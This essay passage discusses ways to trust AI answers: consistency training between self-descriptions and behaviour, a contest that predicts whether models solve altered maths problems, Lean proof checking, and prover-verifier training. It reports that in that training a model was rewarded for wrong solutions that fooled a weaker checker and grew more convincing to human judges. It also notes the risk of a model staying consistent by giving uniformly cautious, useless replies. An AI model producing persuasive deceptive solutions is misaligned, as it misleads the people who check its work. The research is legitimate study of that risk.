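In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should generalise this kind of training. Ordinary training judges each answer separately, so it can't detect when a model gives left-leaning and right-leaning users different answers. They propose scoring several answers together, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and training the model to raise the average score. One of the answers can be the model's description of its own behaviour.

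A mismatch between description and behaviour can be fixed by changing either one. A child who says she balances but writes 5 for 3x + 5 = 21 could describe the rule she actually uses, or she could start balancing. Pres and colleagues want to use both approaches, the first to make models' accounts more accurate and the second to make models behave as they say they do. Only the first helps someone who needs to know how a model reached an answer it has already given.

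The paper reports no experiment of its own to support its argument. It acknowledges the risk that a model could become consistent by being useless, since a model that gives the same cautious reply to every question never contradicts itself. To prevent this, the paper proposes continuing to reward helpful and specific answers during the same training.

### Will the model solve an altered problem?

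A model's right answer to a hard mathematics problem leaves the same doubt as the child's x = 5. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that addresses this doubt, using problems and models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants receive a problem, a model that solved it, and a type of alteration. Their program must predict whether the model will also solve versions of the problem altered in that way.

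The organisers find the true result by running follow-up tests. For each problem, they write a short program that calculates the correct answer from the problem's numbers. They can then change the sides of a triangle, for example, and know the new correct answer. They can also reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant details or typing errors, or remove a condition so that no answer exists.

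In their examples, Qwen3.5 fell from 100% to 10% on one problem when an expert made it unanswerable, GPT-5.2 from 100% to 60% on another after a rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30% on a third after typing errors were added. These are selected cases, and every figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten attempts at each version. With so few attempts, luck could explain a drop from six right answers to three, but not a drop from ten to one.

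Predicting such failures is difficult even for methods that look inside the model. The organisers tried two on a model with eight billion weights. A probe that read the model's activations was right about 58% of the time, and a method based on the model's confidence while it wrote its chain of thought was right about 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The organisers put the uncertainty at 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe may be no better than guessing. For now, testing a model on an altered problem is the dependable way to find out whether it can solve it. According to the website of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, entries closed on 25 October 2026, and the organisers planned to present the final results at a workshop on 11 December.

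### Checking the answer instead

Someone who only wants to know whether x = 5 is right can put it back into the equation. This check works whether the child used algebra, guessed or copied from a neighbour.

Mathematicians have a much stronger version of this check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the statement and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. The author can be a person or a model and can use any method to find the proof, and nobody has to trust the author. Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one, because the program would accept a correct solution to 3x + 5 = 21 even if the child's homework says 3x + 5 = 20.

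Without such a program, checking can be slow even for experts. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) tested AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, but paid specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade these. They passed proofs with small, easily repaired flaws, and some proofs fell right on the borderline.

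Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. In one role, a strong model was rewarded for correct solutions that a weaker model accepted. In the other, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that fooled the weaker model, which was learning to tell the two apart. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones, which had become more convincing. Even in its honest role, the strong model solved fewer problems than a model trained only for right answers, a difference the researchers called a legibility tax.

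A solution of this kind is a good justification, but it may have nothing to do with how the model found the answer. Although this hardly matters for a single equation, checking one answer doesn't show whether the next will be right. The child with the faulty rule gets 3x + 5 = 20 right but 3x + 5 = 21 wrong, so a user who relies on checking has to check every answer.

Many questions that lay users ask have no such check. Events may eventually show whether a diagnosis was right, but perhaps too late for the patient to act on it. The applicant whose bank refused her a loan wants to know whether her postcode counted against her, which is a question about the process. Resubmitting her application with only the postcode changed is a follow-up test that could answer it, but the bank can do that far more easily than she can.
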